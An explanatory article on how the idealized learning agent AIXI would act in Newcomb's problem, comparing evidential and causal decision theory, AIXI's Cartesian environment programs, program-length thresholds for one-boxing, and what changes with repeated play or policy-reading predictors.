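# Does AIXI two-box on Newcomb's problem?

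## AIXI, its separation from the world, and Newcomb's problem

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 to settle, in theory, how an agent should act if it starts out knowing nothing about its surroundings, wants as much reward as possible and has unlimited computing power. No computer can finish the calculation, but researchers still use AIXI as a standard. For example, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) presents it as the upper bound on the Legg-Hutter score, a formal measure of machine intelligence. The score is the reward an agent can expect across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more.

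Newcomb's problem is a philosophical puzzle older than AIXI, named after the physicist William Newcomb and published by Robert Nozick in 1969. It is relevant to AIXI because AIXI's definition places the agent outside the world it acts on, while Newcomb's problem describes a world that contains a good forecast of the agent. People who study idealized agents disagree about what AIXI would do in this problem.

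### Two boxes and a predictor

In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a very reliable predictor, often called Omega, forecast the agent's choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing and left the box empty if it forecast two-boxing. The agent knows all this, and the contents of the boxes are fixed before it chooses.

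| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The case for two-boxing is an argument from dominance. In either column, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more. No choice made now can change whether the money is already there, so the agent should take both.

The case for one-boxing compares the expected payoff of each choice. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018) calculate these payoffs in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*. Suppose the predictor errs with probability ε. An agent that one-boxes finds the million with probability 1 − ε, so its expected payoff is (1 − ε) × $1,000,000. An agent that two-boxes always gets $1,000 and finds the million only if the predictor errs, so its expected payoff is $1,000 + ε × $1,000,000. At an error rate of 1%, the expected payoff is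 $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing. One-boxing has the higher expected payoff as long as the error rate is below 49.95%, so the predictor only has to be slightly better than chance.

That low threshold makes the problem less strange. Everitt and colleagues argue that weak versions of it are common, as when an employer tries to predict whether an employee will be trustworthy. An AI system would be even easier to predict, since the predictor might have its source code.

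Decision theorists have built a general theory around each argument. Both theories multiply payoffs by probabilities and add up the results. Write s for the hidden state (here, whether the opaque box is full or empty), a for the action, and u(s, a) for the payoff that the two together produce. Evidential decision theory (EDT) gives an action the value

$$V_{\text{EDT}}(a)=\sum_s P(s\mid a)\,u(s,a)$$

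and causal decision theory (CDT) gives it the value

$$V_{\text{CDT}}(a)=\sum_s P(s)\,u(s,a).$$

EDT and CDT differ only in how they weigh the hidden state. EDT uses P(s | a), the state's probability given that the agent takes action a. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes an EDT agent as picking the action that would be the best news to learn it had performed. CDT uses P(s), on the ground that an action should not change the agent's beliefs about things the action cannot cause.

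In Newcomb's problem, EDT values one-boxing at $990,000 and two-boxing at $11,000, as above, so the agent one-boxes. Under CDT, if the box has an even chance of being full, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for any value of P(s), and the calculation doesn't use the predictor's accuracy.

EDT agents get rich on Newcomb's problem, but they seem to choose wrongly in a second puzzle, in which a parasite makes its hosts fond of cats and an agent must decide whether to pet a kitten. In the version that Everitt and colleagues calculate, petting is worth 1 and infection is worth −10. Half of all agents are infected; 80% of the infected pet the kitten, and 20% of the healthy do. Under EDT, petting is worth −7 and abstaining −2, so the agent leaves the kitten alone, although this doesn't cure an infection. Under CDT, petting is worth −4 and abstaining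 −5, so the agent pets the kitten, which does seem right. Philosophers are split over Newcomb's problem as well. In a 2009 survey with 931 responses, 31.4% favoured two-boxing and 21.3% one-boxing.

How EDT calculates P(s | a) matters a good deal for AIXI. In Newcomb's problem, EDT uses Bayes' rule to derive it from P(a | s), for example the probability that the agent one-boxes given that the box is full. An agent that reasons this way needs a model of the world that assigns probabilities to its own actions.

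### How AIXI chooses

AIXI interacts with its environment in cycles. In each cycle it outputs an action and receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. Nonzero rewards can be rare. For example, an agent that plays chess might receive +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 in every other cycle. AIXI aims to maximize its total reward over its lifetime.

AIXI does not know what produces its percepts, so it needs hypotheses. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes the agent and the environment as two machines connected by two tapes. The agent writes an action on the first tape. The environment reads it and writes a percept on the second tape, which the agent reads, and the cycle repeats. Each machine also has a private work tape that the other cannot reach. AIXI's hypotheses, its environment programs, are all the programs that could take in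 actions and output percepts. Each is deterministic, but they also cover chance, because a noisy environment amounts to a mixture of deterministic ones.

Infinitely many programs fit any finite stretch of experience, and AIXI needs a way to rank them. *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Catt, 2022) illustrates this with the sequence 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, which begins both π and 355/113. The two first differ at the eighth digit, which is 6 for π and 9 for the fraction. Epicurus advised keeping every theory that fits the observations, and Occam's razor favours the simplest. Ray Solomonoff's universal prior, from the 1960s, does both. It keeps every program and gives a program of L bits a starting weight of 2 to the power of −L. Each additional bit halves the weight, so a program ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight.

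AIXI learns by elimination. When a percept arrives, AIXI checks what each program would have output given the actions AIXI actually took, and discards every program whose output doesn't match the percept. The remaining programs keep their relative weights. In Catt's example, the eighth digit would rule out one of the two candidates.

To see how AIXI chooses, suppose it has one cycle left, it can pull a left or a right lever, and only two programs are consistent with its percepts so far (in reality there would be infinitely many). The first program has 10 bits and outputs a reward of 1 for the left lever and 0 for the right. The second has 12 bits and outputs 0 for the left lever and 3 for the right. The first is two bits shorter, so it has four times the weight of the second. The expected reward is 4/5 × 1 = 0.8 for the left lever and 1/5 × 3 = 0.6 for the right, so AIXI pulls the left lever.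 If an earlier percept had contradicted the first program, AIXI would pull the right lever.

With more cycles to go, AIXI has to plan, because what it does now affects what it can earn later. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, puts the whole procedure on one line:

$$a_k:=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

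Here k is the current cycle and m is the last one. The action, observation and reward of cycle k are aₖ, oₖ and rₖ. The variable q stands for an environment program, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. U is a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program, and U(q, a₁…aₘ) is the string of percepts it outputs when it runs q on the actions a₁ to aₘ.

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum takes one complete sequence of actions and one complete sequence of percepts, and adds up the weights of all programs that turn the first into the second. Since both sequences start at cycle 1 and include what has already happened, a program that contradicts the history never enters the sum, which is why the striking-out needs no symbol of its own. The square bracket holds the reward from now to the end of the agent's life. Each remaining Σ averages over the percepts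 that might come in a given cycle, and each max picks the best action for that cycle. They alternate because AIXI will see each percept before it has to choose again. The "arg max" at the front returns the best action itself, where a plain "max" would return its value. (The weights do not add up to 1. Dividing them by their total would change every action's score by the same factor and leave the winner where it was.)

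### Outside the world, looking in

The argument about Newcomb's problem turns on two features of this equation.

The first is that each environment program takes actions as free input and does not predict them. In the notation of Hutter's 2003 exposition, actions are always conditions. The environment has a probability of producing certain percepts *if* the agent acts in a certain way, but AIXI's equation has no term for how likely the agent is to act that way. The EDT calculation needed such a term, P(a | s), the chance that the agent one-boxes given a full box. The weight of a surviving program also doesn't depend on which action AIXI considers, so a 50-bit program has a weight of 2 to the power of −50 whether AIXI is considering one box or two.

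The second feature is that a percept may depend on AIXI's actions up to and including the current cycle, but not on later ones. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, build this into the machine that runs the programs, which reads the actions only up to cycle t before it produces the percept of cycle t. A program may guess what AIXI will do in cycle 5 and show that guess in cycle 3, but the percept of cycle 3 cannot depend on the action of cycle 5 itself. The rule restricts only the percepts a program produces, not the order in which it does its internal work.

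Together, these features mean that AIXI and its environment interact only through AIXI's actions and percepts. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020) states that, as a result, once the past and AIXI's decision are given, the environment's output cannot depend on AIXI's policy (the rule that assigns an action to every possible history) or on how unsure AIXI was about what it would decide. The environment can respond to what AIXI does, but it has no access to the kind of agent AIXI is except through AIXI's past actions. Omega's predictions rely on access to the kind of agent it is predicting.

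Wyeth and Hutter call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist", after Descartes' separation of mind and matter, and compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not suppose that the game is computing the player. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) also calls this arrangement "dualistic". It contrasts AIXI with an embedded agent, which is part of the world it reasons about, so the world may contain copies of it. Everitt and colleagues point out that the Cartesian picture is accurate enough for a chess program, because the program affects the board only through its moves. The picture is less accurate for a robot in a room with its own power cable, because the robot could unplug itself.

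AIXI is also separated from the world because it is uncomputable. Its equation sums over every program, and no general method can determine which programs will ever produce the required output. AIXI is only what Hutter calls "limit-computable", which means that a machine could keep revising its guess at AIXI's next action and eventually settle on the right one, but nobody could be sure that it had settled. Every hypothesis AIXI considers is a program that an ordinary computer could run, so no hypothesis can contain AIXI itself or a predictor that carries out AIXI's full calculation. If an environment program contains an Omega that predicts AIXI correctly, that Omega must do so in some other way.

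It is therefore not obvious how to pose Newcomb's problem to such an agent. Everitt and colleagues hold that Cartesian decision theory cannot properly state the problem, because it needs a probability for each percept given each action, and it is unclear what those probabilities should be when the hidden state is tied to the agent's choice. AIXI, however, takes these probabilities from the programs consistent with its history so far. Omega fills the opaque box before AIXI chooses, but AIXI observes the contents only afterwards, as a percept from a program that has already read its action.

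## Which boxes AIXI takes when it plays once

AIXI's choice depends on how the environment programs consistent with its experience fill the opaque box. Suppose AIXI will play only once, but already knows a lot about the world, understands the offer, and has seen good evidence of the predictor's skill. Without this background, it could only guess, like any learner in the first round of a game it knows nothing about. People who debate this case mostly start from the same three kinds of environment program, but disagree about how much weight each kind would have.

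### Full boxes, empty boxes and boxes that depend on the action

Whatever AIXI does, the opaque box already contains the million in a full-box program and is empty in an empty-box program. An action-dependent program computes the box's content from the action AIXI gives it as input, so the box is full if AIXI takes only the opaque box and empty if it takes both.

| | AIXI takes one box | AIXI takes both |
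|---|---|---|
| Full-box program | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Empty-box program | $0 | $1,000 |
| Action-dependent program | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

AIXI tries both actions on every surviving program. When it considers taking both boxes, a full-box program stays in the calculation and returns $1,001,000, even though the predictor would then have made a mistake.

The case for two-boxing is that taking both boxes yields $1,000 more under both full-box and empty-box programs. These programs also fit everything else AIXI has learned about boxes, whose contents do not change when somebody reaches for them. An action-dependent program needs extra machinery to make the contents depend on AIXI's choice, so AIXI should give it very little weight.

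"Very little" has to mean something definite here, because the stakes are lopsided. If the content doesn't depend on the action, one-boxing costs AIXI $1,000. If it does, two-boxing costs AIXI $999,000. Let f, e and p be the shares of the total weight that belong to full-box, empty-box and action-dependent programs, so that f + e + p = 1. The expected payoffs are

$$V(\text{one box})=1{,}000{,}000\,(f+p),\qquad V(\text{both})=1{,}000{,}000\,f+1{,}000.$$

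One-boxing's expected payoff is therefore higher by 1,000,000p − 1,000 dollars, so AIXI takes one box when p exceeds 0.001. The share f cancels out, so AIXI's choice doesn't depend on whether it expects the box to be full.

This threshold corresponds to a difference in program length. Suppose all three kinds of program fit AIXI's history equally well. If the action-dependent programs are 5 bits longer than the rest, p is 1/33 and one-boxing leads by about $29,300. At 9 bits it still leads by about $950. At 10 bits two-boxing leads by $24, and at 20 bits by $999. So AIXI two-boxes only if the full-box and empty-box programs are shorter by about 10 bits or more. That is little more than one character of ordinary text, and a different choice of universal machine could change program lengths by more than that.

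The threshold for p is the transparent box's prize divided by the opaque box's. With $1 in the transparent box, p only has to exceed one in a million, so the action-dependent programs can be about 20 bits longer than the others. With $999,999 in it, they must have almost all the weight. CDT recommends two-boxing in all of these cases if the agent assumes it can't influence what is in the opaque box. AIXI doesn't assume this in advance and has to learn from its programs what its actions influence.

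### Programs in which the predictor is always right

Action-dependent programs do not break the rule in Hutter's model that a percept may not depend on later actions, because a program receives the action before it has to reveal the content of the box.

The simplest way to exploit this is to leave the content undetermined until AIXI acts. The program simulates the room, the boxes and the predictor, but in place of the content it stores the instruction "a million if the action is one-boxing, otherwise nothing", which it carries out when AIXI acts. Programmers call such a deferred instruction a "thunk". A similar program simulates two histories from the moment the predictor prepares the box, one for each forecast, and deletes the history that AIXI's action contradicts. Both programs pay $1,000,000 for one box and $1,000 for two, so both count towards p.

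One defence of a program that uses AIXI's action to fill the box at an earlier simulated time appeals to determinism. In a deterministic world, AIXI could have chosen otherwise only if the early state of the universe had been different, and a predictor who had studied that state would then have made a different forecast. On this view, the program is a crude but fair picture of a world with a good predictor. But the early state of a universe leaves traces everywhere. A program that stores AIXI's future action there must let the predictor see it while keeping it out of every percept that AIXI receives before acting. The opaque box hides the money, but the program must also account for why nothing else reveals the action.

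Another candidate program starts from axioms describing the physical world outside AIXI and AIXI's actions so far. It searches for a proof that AIXI's next input bit is 1, or that it is 0, and outputs whichever value it proves first. It never simulates the world step by step, so it doesn't need a value for the box's content until AIXI looks.

Whether the program favours one-boxing depends on its axioms. If they completely describe the predictor and what it knows, they determine the box's content before AIXI acts, and the program is a complicated full-box or empty-box program. If the axioms leave the forecast open but include a law that forecasts match choices, then "AIXI takes one box" implies a full box, and the program is action-dependent. Axioms that included both the complete description and the law would contradict one of AIXI's two possible actions. Since anything follows from a contradiction,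 the program's output for that action would be arbitrary.

The strangest candidate program fixes the box's contents in advance and loops forever if AIXI's action differs from the prediction. The loop adds only one clause to the program. There are two versions, one for each prediction.

| | AIXI takes one box | AIXI takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Full box, loops if the forecast is wrong | $1,000,000 | no percept, counts as 0 |
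| Empty box, loops if the forecast is wrong | no percept, counts as 0 | $1,000 |

The zeros are there because a program stuck in a loop outputs no percept, and so adds nothing to an action's value in AIXI's equation. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing percept as the agent's death, since an agent that receives no percept can never act again. They prove that a reward-maximizing agent treats death exactly like a state that gives zero reward forever.

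Together, the two looping programs imitate an action-dependent one. Of the two, only the full-box program favours one-boxing, because it removes the $1,001,000 payoff for taking both boxes. If there are no action-dependent programs, every other program, including the looping empty-box one, favours two-boxing by $1,000. AIXI then takes one box if the looping full-box program has more than 1/1,001 of the weight, which is almost the same threshold as before.

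This result depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. Subtracting $1,001,000 from every payoff makes the best outcome worth 0 and all the others negative. The gaps between payoffs stay the same, so the better choice under an ordinary program doesn't change. But silence still counts as 0, which is now as good as the best outcome. Under the looping full-box program, two-boxing becomes better by $1,000. Under the looping empty-box program, one-boxing becomes better by $1,000,000, because taking one box triggers the loop and AIXI avoids a large negative reward. Martin and colleagues prove a general version of this reversal. An agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if rewards are never negative and seeks it if they are always negative.

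The predictor is the same on both scales, so the looping program is a poor model of a reliable predictor. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that a program's silence can be read as total ignorance about what comes next just as naturally as it can be read as death, and they study other ways to compute expected utility on that reading. Another option is to redistribute the silent program's weight among the programs that do answer, but that would treat the action as evidence, which AIXI's equation does not do.

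### The predictor's record with other players

All these programs exist among AIXI's hypotheses, so the dispute is about their length. The main objection to them concerns the predictor's other games.

Suppose that before AIXI plays, it watches the predictor play against 1,000 other agents. About half of them take one box, in no obvious order. AIXI sees the predictor prepare the boxes before each choice, and every forecast turns out right. AIXI's own two boxes stay in view, untouched, throughout. A program that stores the forecasts and the choices as separate lists needs about 2,000 bits, while one that derives both from the same facts about each player needs at most about 1,000. AIXI gives the shorter program roughly 2 to the power of 1,000 times the weight, so it will certainly connect forecasts with choices.

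The natural connection is a common cause. The predictor studies how a player thinks, and the player then acts on that same thinking. If the program carries this over to AIXI's own game, the predictor studies AIXI's definition, makes a forecast, and fills the box or leaves it empty, all without reading AIXI's action. To make the box's content depend on the action, the program needs an exception that, when the player is AIXI, skips the study and looks up the action at the right place in AIXI's long sequence of actions. The exception makes the program longer but doesn't help it reproduce anything AIXI has seen. The looping clause has the same defect. For every looping full-box program, a shorter one without the clause produces the same percepts up to the choice. The clause matters only if it adds less than about 10 bits.

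AIXI gives more weight to the law that forecasts match choices if the predictor has never been wrong, because the law is then short to state. But AIXI also has to account for how the predictor walks, talks and reasons, and a program that simulates all this may produce the forecasts without any extra code. If the predictor erred in 10 of the 1,000 games, a program built on the law would need roughly 80 bits to list the exceptions, while a program that simulated the predictor's method could reproduce its mistakes without a list.

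Defenders of one-boxing have two replies. One is that AIXI is so unlike the other players that their games may be little evidence about its own. Someone who saw software predict the output of short computer programs would not conclude that it could predict a human being. This is a fair point, but it does little to support one-boxing, because if AIXI learns nothing about how the predictor handles players like itself, it has no reason to link what is in the opaque box to its own action.

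The other reply is better. Every useful environment program must already connect AIXI's actions to something, for example by turning them into voltages in a robot's arm. AIXI has no built-in idea of a body. It learns what it controls, and if the content of a box varies with its actions, AIXI controls the box as much as it controls the arm. A program that already has a routine for looking up AIXI's actions might need fewer than a hundred extra bits to use it a second time, and a camera gives AIXI far more data than that in a fraction of a second.

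None of this data bears on the question before the first game. Until AIXI chooses, a full-box program and an action-dependent one can agree on every percept, so no amount of video will separate them. (Percepts from many rounds would start to separate them, which is why some people expect AIXI to learn to one-box.) Only their difference in length counts, and a hundred bits would be ten times the 10-bit margin. Two-boxing therefore looks more likely for an experienced AIXI that plays once. But nobody has written these programs out and counted the bits, and 10 bits is a narrow margin for a claim about all of AIXI's hypotheses.

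### Whether AIXI can face the problem at all

A quicker argument for one-boxing starts from the definition of Newcomb's problem, which requires the agent to know that the predictor is reliable. A full-box or empty-box program makes the predictor wrong for one of AIXI's two actions, while an action-dependent program makes it right for both. According to this argument, if AIXI accepts that the predictor is reliable, most of its weight must lie on action-dependent programs, so it takes one box. If it takes both, it hasn't yet seen enough evidence to be facing Newcomb's problem.

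The definition also requires that the content be settled before the choice, and that the agent know this. A human two-boxer can easily accept both conditions. She thinks that the predictor has correctly foreseen what she will do, and that the box would hold the same amount if she did something else. To believe that the predictor has foreseen her actual choice, she needs some expectation of what that choice will be. AIXI's equation has no term for such an expectation. AIXI therefore has no exact counterpart to the human two-boxer's belief in the predictor, and the two sides of the dispute partly disagree about what to substitute for it.

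The predictor cannot run AIXI's uncomputable calculation, but it might be able to predict AIXI's choice by reasoning about it. Similarly, someone who could never compute AIXI's chess moves can still predict that AIXI will beat them if it knows the rules and is playing to win. Suppose the predictor can establish that AIXI gives action-dependent programs less than a thousandth of the weight. It then knows that AIXI will take both boxes, so it leaves the opaque box empty and its forecast comes true. A forecast of one-boxing would have been wrong, because AIXI would have taken both boxes anyway. This reasoning is sound if the premise about weights is true, but that premise is the same claim about program lengths that was already in dispute.

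AIXI can also work out the forecast by simulating the predictor, which is computable and so contained in full in some environment program. It then treats the forecast as a settled fact, expects the opaque box to be empty, takes both boxes and collects the $1,000 it expected. Decision theorists use the name "agent simulates predictor" for this kind of case, in which the agent has more computing power than the predictor.

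A cruder predictor leads to the same result. Suppose it simulates the player for a long but limited time and fills the opaque box only if the simulated player definitely takes just that box. To simulate AIXI, it would have to simulate AIXI's model of the predictor, which contains a simulation of AIXI, and so on. The predictor runs out of time and leaves the box empty. AIXI foresees this and takes both boxes.

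An agent that can work out the forecast could refute it by taking both boxes whenever the predictor expects one and one box whenever it expects both. No predictor could be reliable against an agent that did this. AIXI, however, would do it only if it increased its reward. If AIXI knows that the opaque box is empty, it takes both boxes and gets $1,000 instead of nothing. If it knows that the box is full, it also takes both and gets $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. A forecast of two-boxing is therefore the only one that stays correct if AIXI works it out.

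### Rewards that depend on the policy

*Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* raises a more basic doubt about whether Newcomb's problem fits into AIXI's framework. It separates the part of an agent that forms beliefs from the part that makes decisions, and the belief-forming part can assign probabilities to the agent's decisions. It then proves that for any such agent and any number n, there is a problem with n options in which the agent assigns a probability of at least 1 − 1/n to making a bad choice.

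The proof uses a predictor that knows the agent's beliefs. Suppose there are two opaque boxes, and the agent thinks it is 70% likely to choose the left one. The predictor puts the reward in a box the agent thinks it is at most 50% likely to choose, which here is the right-hand box. The agent knows this rule, so it knows where the reward is, but it still thinks it is 70% likely to choose the left one. With n boxes, the predictor picks one that the agent gives a probability of at most 1/n, and such a box always exists.

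AIXI escapes the theorem because, as noted earlier, its environment cannot respond to its policy or to its uncertainty about its own choice. If R is the reward, X an action and P(X) the agent's own probability of taking it, the framework requires

$$\mathbb{E}[R\mid X,\;P(X)=p]=\mathbb{E}[R\mid X,\;P(X)=q]$$

for all values of p and q (here p is just a probability, not the share of action-dependent programs). The paper regards this as a restriction that makes AIXI unrealistic, since an agent that is part of the world can expect others to study it and to exploit what they find.

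The same restriction applies to the paper's own version of Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor estimates the probability ω that the player will take one box and then fills the box with probability ω. The paper advises the player to take both boxes if the predictor knows no more about her than she does, and one box if its knowledge is almost complete. An environment program can contain a value for ω, but it cannot derive that value from AIXI's policy. If ω is the same for both actions, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000ω dollars and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more.

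Ordinary reinforcement learning has the same limitation. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car. Other drivers learn to anticipate its driving style, so they respond to its policy as well as to its individual manoeuvres. The paper's small agent judges a policy by its worst case over a set of hypotheses, and it found the best strategy in Newcomb's problem.

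How much the restriction matters for AIXI in a single game depends on the predictor. In some versions of the problem, the predictor leaves the box empty if it expects the player to choose at random. A player who tosses a coin and ends up taking one box then gets nothing, while a player who was always going to take one box gets the million. An environment program receives only the action, which is the same in both cases, so it cannot distinguish the two players. But AIXI never chooses at random, because its equation picks out one action at any point in its history (given some rule for ties). In a single game against a perfect predictor, any change of policy that matters therefore also changes the action. This means an action-dependent program can assign the correct payoff to each choice, although it does so by making the box's contents depend on the action, whereas the predictor actually based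 its prediction on AIXI's definition.

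## What changes with repeated play or a model of one's own actions

If AIXI plays only once, its observations before the game can't show whether the contents of the opaque box depend on its choice. Playing many rounds might provide evidence of this. An agent with a model of its own actions might not need that evidence, because it could treat its choice as a sign of what the predictor had forecast.

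### Learning to one-box

Many people expect any reinforcement learner to one-box after enough rounds, and a simple learner shows why. It records the average payoff of each action, usually takes the one with the higher average, and occasionally tries the other. If the predictor errs 1% of the time, the averages approach EDT's values of $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, even though the learner has no model of the predictor. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) ran basic learners on a version of Newcomb's problem, and they settled on the action with the highest expected payoff.

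The learner must occasionally try one-boxing, which means taking only the opaque box. If it always takes both boxes, it finds the opaque one empty every time, collects $1,000 a round, and sees no evidence that one-boxing would earn it $1 million.

AIXI tries something new only if it expects the trial to increase its total reward over its remaining life. Suppose it has N rounds left and only two hypotheses: the opaque box is always empty, or its content depends on the action. One-boxing once costs $1,000 if the box is always empty. If the content depends on the action, AIXI gains $999,000 over two-boxing in this round and in every later one. The trial is worthwhile if programs for the second hypothesis have more than 1/(999N + 1) of the weight. For one round, this is the threshold of 0.001 from the single game. For 1,000 rounds it is about one in a million, so these programs can be about 20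 bits longer than the always-empty ones, instead of 10. If they were 100 bits longer, AIXI would need about 10²⁷ remaining rounds to justify the trial.

Two-boxing in the meantime teaches AIXI nothing, because both hypotheses predict an empty box. Their relative weight stays the same while N shrinks, so if trying one-boxing isn't worthwhile in the first round, it won't be worthwhile later.

This is an example of a general weakness. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) points out that AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not of those it doesn't take. An AIXI that always two-boxes will correctly expect $1,000 a round, but it may be wrong forever about what one-boxing would earn, because it explores too little to correct the bias of its prior.

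That bias depends on the universal machine that runs AIXI's programs. Leike and Hutter prove that a bad choice of machine can dictate AIXI's behaviour. They pick any computable policy and construct an environment that behaves normally while AIXI follows it, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. They then choose a machine on which this environment has a very short program. While AIXI follows the policy, it never sees evidence that would rule this environment out. It deviates only if the policy's expected reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, falls to some small number ε or below. Two-boxing with an empty box gives about 0.001 on that scale, so an ε of 0.0005 would be enough to keep AIXI two-boxing, and a different machine would keep it one-boxing. If AIXI's lifetime is finite, for every policy there is a machine that makes AIXI follow it to the end.

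Leike and Hutter regard these machines as unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. They suggest adding a separate exploration rule to AIXI. This is generally risky because the agent would have to try actions it expects to greatly reduce its reward, but in Newcomb's problem a trial costs only $1,000.

Even so, AIXI might not learn what the simple learner does. The simple learner has only two averages and no model of how the box gets filled. AIXI's mixture also includes the common-cause program, in which the predictor bases its forecast on a study of AIXI's definition. If the forecasts are always right, this program and an action-dependent one produce the same percepts for the actions AIXI actually takes. They differ only in what would have happened if AIXI had acted differently, so their relative weight never changes, however many rounds AIXI plays.

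Coin tosses could separate the common-cause program from the action-dependent one. Suppose an engineer overrides AIXI and lets coin tosses decide its actions for 200 rounds. If every forecast still comes true, the common-cause program needs about 200 extra bits to account for the tosses, while the action-dependent program reads the actions as input. This would more than offset a 100-bit disadvantage for the action-dependent program. But a predictor that has only studied AIXI can't foresee coin tosses, so about half of its forecasts would be wrong, and these errors would count against the action-dependent programs.

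Repeated play also gives AIXI an ordinary causal reason to one-box. Suppose the predictor fills the opaque box whenever the player took one box in the previous round. One-boxing then gives up $1,000 now for $1,000,000 in the next round. A CDT agent would also one-box for this reason, and both agents would two-box in the last round, when their choice can no longer affect a later prediction. One-boxing during a long game is therefore weak evidence of what AIXI would do in a one-round game.

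### Predictors that read the policy

Exploration helps only if the predictor foresees each individual choice. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study a predictor that knows the learner's policy, including any probabilities in it, but not which action the learner will draw. In their version, one-boxing pays 10 if the opaque box is full and 0 if it is empty, and two-boxing pays 15 or 5 in the same cases. The probability that the box is full equals the learner's probability of one-boxing.

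A learner that always one-boxes gets 10 per round, and one that always two-boxes gets 5. But a learner that one-boxes 90% of the time averages 9 in its one-boxing rounds and 14 in its two-boxing rounds, so it shifts towards two-boxing. By the time it one-boxes only 10% of the time, the averages have dropped to 1 and 6, and two-boxing still looks better by 5. Exploration therefore leads this learner to the worse policy, although it helped the simple learner above.

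Bell and colleagues study learners that estimate the value of each action and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate. They prove that if the estimates become accurate and the policy converges, it must converge to a "ratifiable" policy, which uses only actions that are best given that the agent has that policy. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to always two-box. A learner that stops exploring can keep one-boxing, but only because it no longer finds out what two-boxing would pay. In other problems, some learners never converge to any policy.

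The result doesn't cover AIXI, which reasons from models of its environment instead of storing a value for each action. Bell and colleagues also note that the difficulty disappears and the game becomes an ordinary learning problem if the predictor forecasts the action itself with a fixed accuracy and the agent can't randomize unpredictably. This case is closer to AIXI's situation because AIXI never randomizes.

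An agent can avoid the trap by evaluating whole policies, as the worst-case agent of Aryal and colleagues does. Its method, infra-Bayesianism, lets it leave some of its hypotheses without probabilities. In their Newcomb experiment, the transparent box held $1 and the opaque box $10 or nothing. The predictor read the agent's probability p of one-boxing and had an accuracy α between 0.5 (guessing) and 1 (perfect). It forecast one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + 1 − α, which gives an expected payoff of

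$$10\,[\,p(2\alpha-1)+1-\alpha\,]+(1-p).$$

The expected payoff increases with the probability of one-boxing, p, if the predictor's accuracy, α, is above 0.55. With a perfect predictor, always one-boxing earns $10 and always two-boxing earns $1. If the predictor guesses at random, they earn $5 and $6 on average. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent chose the best policy on both sides of the threshold. But it knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn. Its success shows the benefit of a model in which the forecast depends on the policy, a dependence that AIXI's environment programs can't express.

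### Actions as evidence

AIXI also assigns no probabilities to its own actions. Everitt and colleagues study agents that do. In their model, a hidden state influences both the agent's action and its percept, and the agent has a probability for each of its actions given each hidden state. The dualistic formula does not specify the probabilities of percepts. CDT can provide them by treating the action as an intervention from outside, and EDT can provide them by treating it as evidence.

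In Newcomb's problem, let the box be full or empty with equal probability, and let the predictor err 1% of the time. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{full}\mid\text{one box})=\frac{0.99\times0.5}{0.99\times0.5+0.01\times0.5}=0.99,$$

and the same calculation gives 0.01 for two-boxing. EDT uses these two numbers and one-boxes. CDT leaves the probability at 0.5 for both actions and two-boxes for the extra $1,000.

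When an agent acts more than once, EDT splits into two theories. Action-evidential theory uses only the next action as evidence, while policy-evidential theory uses everything the agent plans to do. CDT doesn't split, because planned interventions carry no evidence about the hidden state. Everitt and colleagues implemented all three theories and tested them on extended versions of Newcomb's problem.

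| | Causal theory | Both evidential theories |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Newcomb | Two-box | One-box |
| With a contract | Sign it, then one-box | Refuse it and one-box |
| With a chance to look | Indifferent to looking, two-box | Don't look, one-box |

The contract costs $300,000 and fines the agent $2,000 if it later takes both boxes. The agent can sign before the prediction is made, so signing can cause the predictor to fill the box. A causal agent values signing and then one-boxing at $700,000, and refusing and then two-boxing at $501,000, so it signs. The fine then makes one-boxing the better choice. The evidential agents expect $990,000 without a contract, so they have no reason to buy one.

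In the other variation, the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. Once an evidential agent has seen the contents, its action is no longer evidence about them, so it takes both boxes. The agent foresees this and refuses to look. The policy "look, then one-box anyway" also scores $990,000 under policy-evidential theory, but the agent couldn't keep to it after looking.

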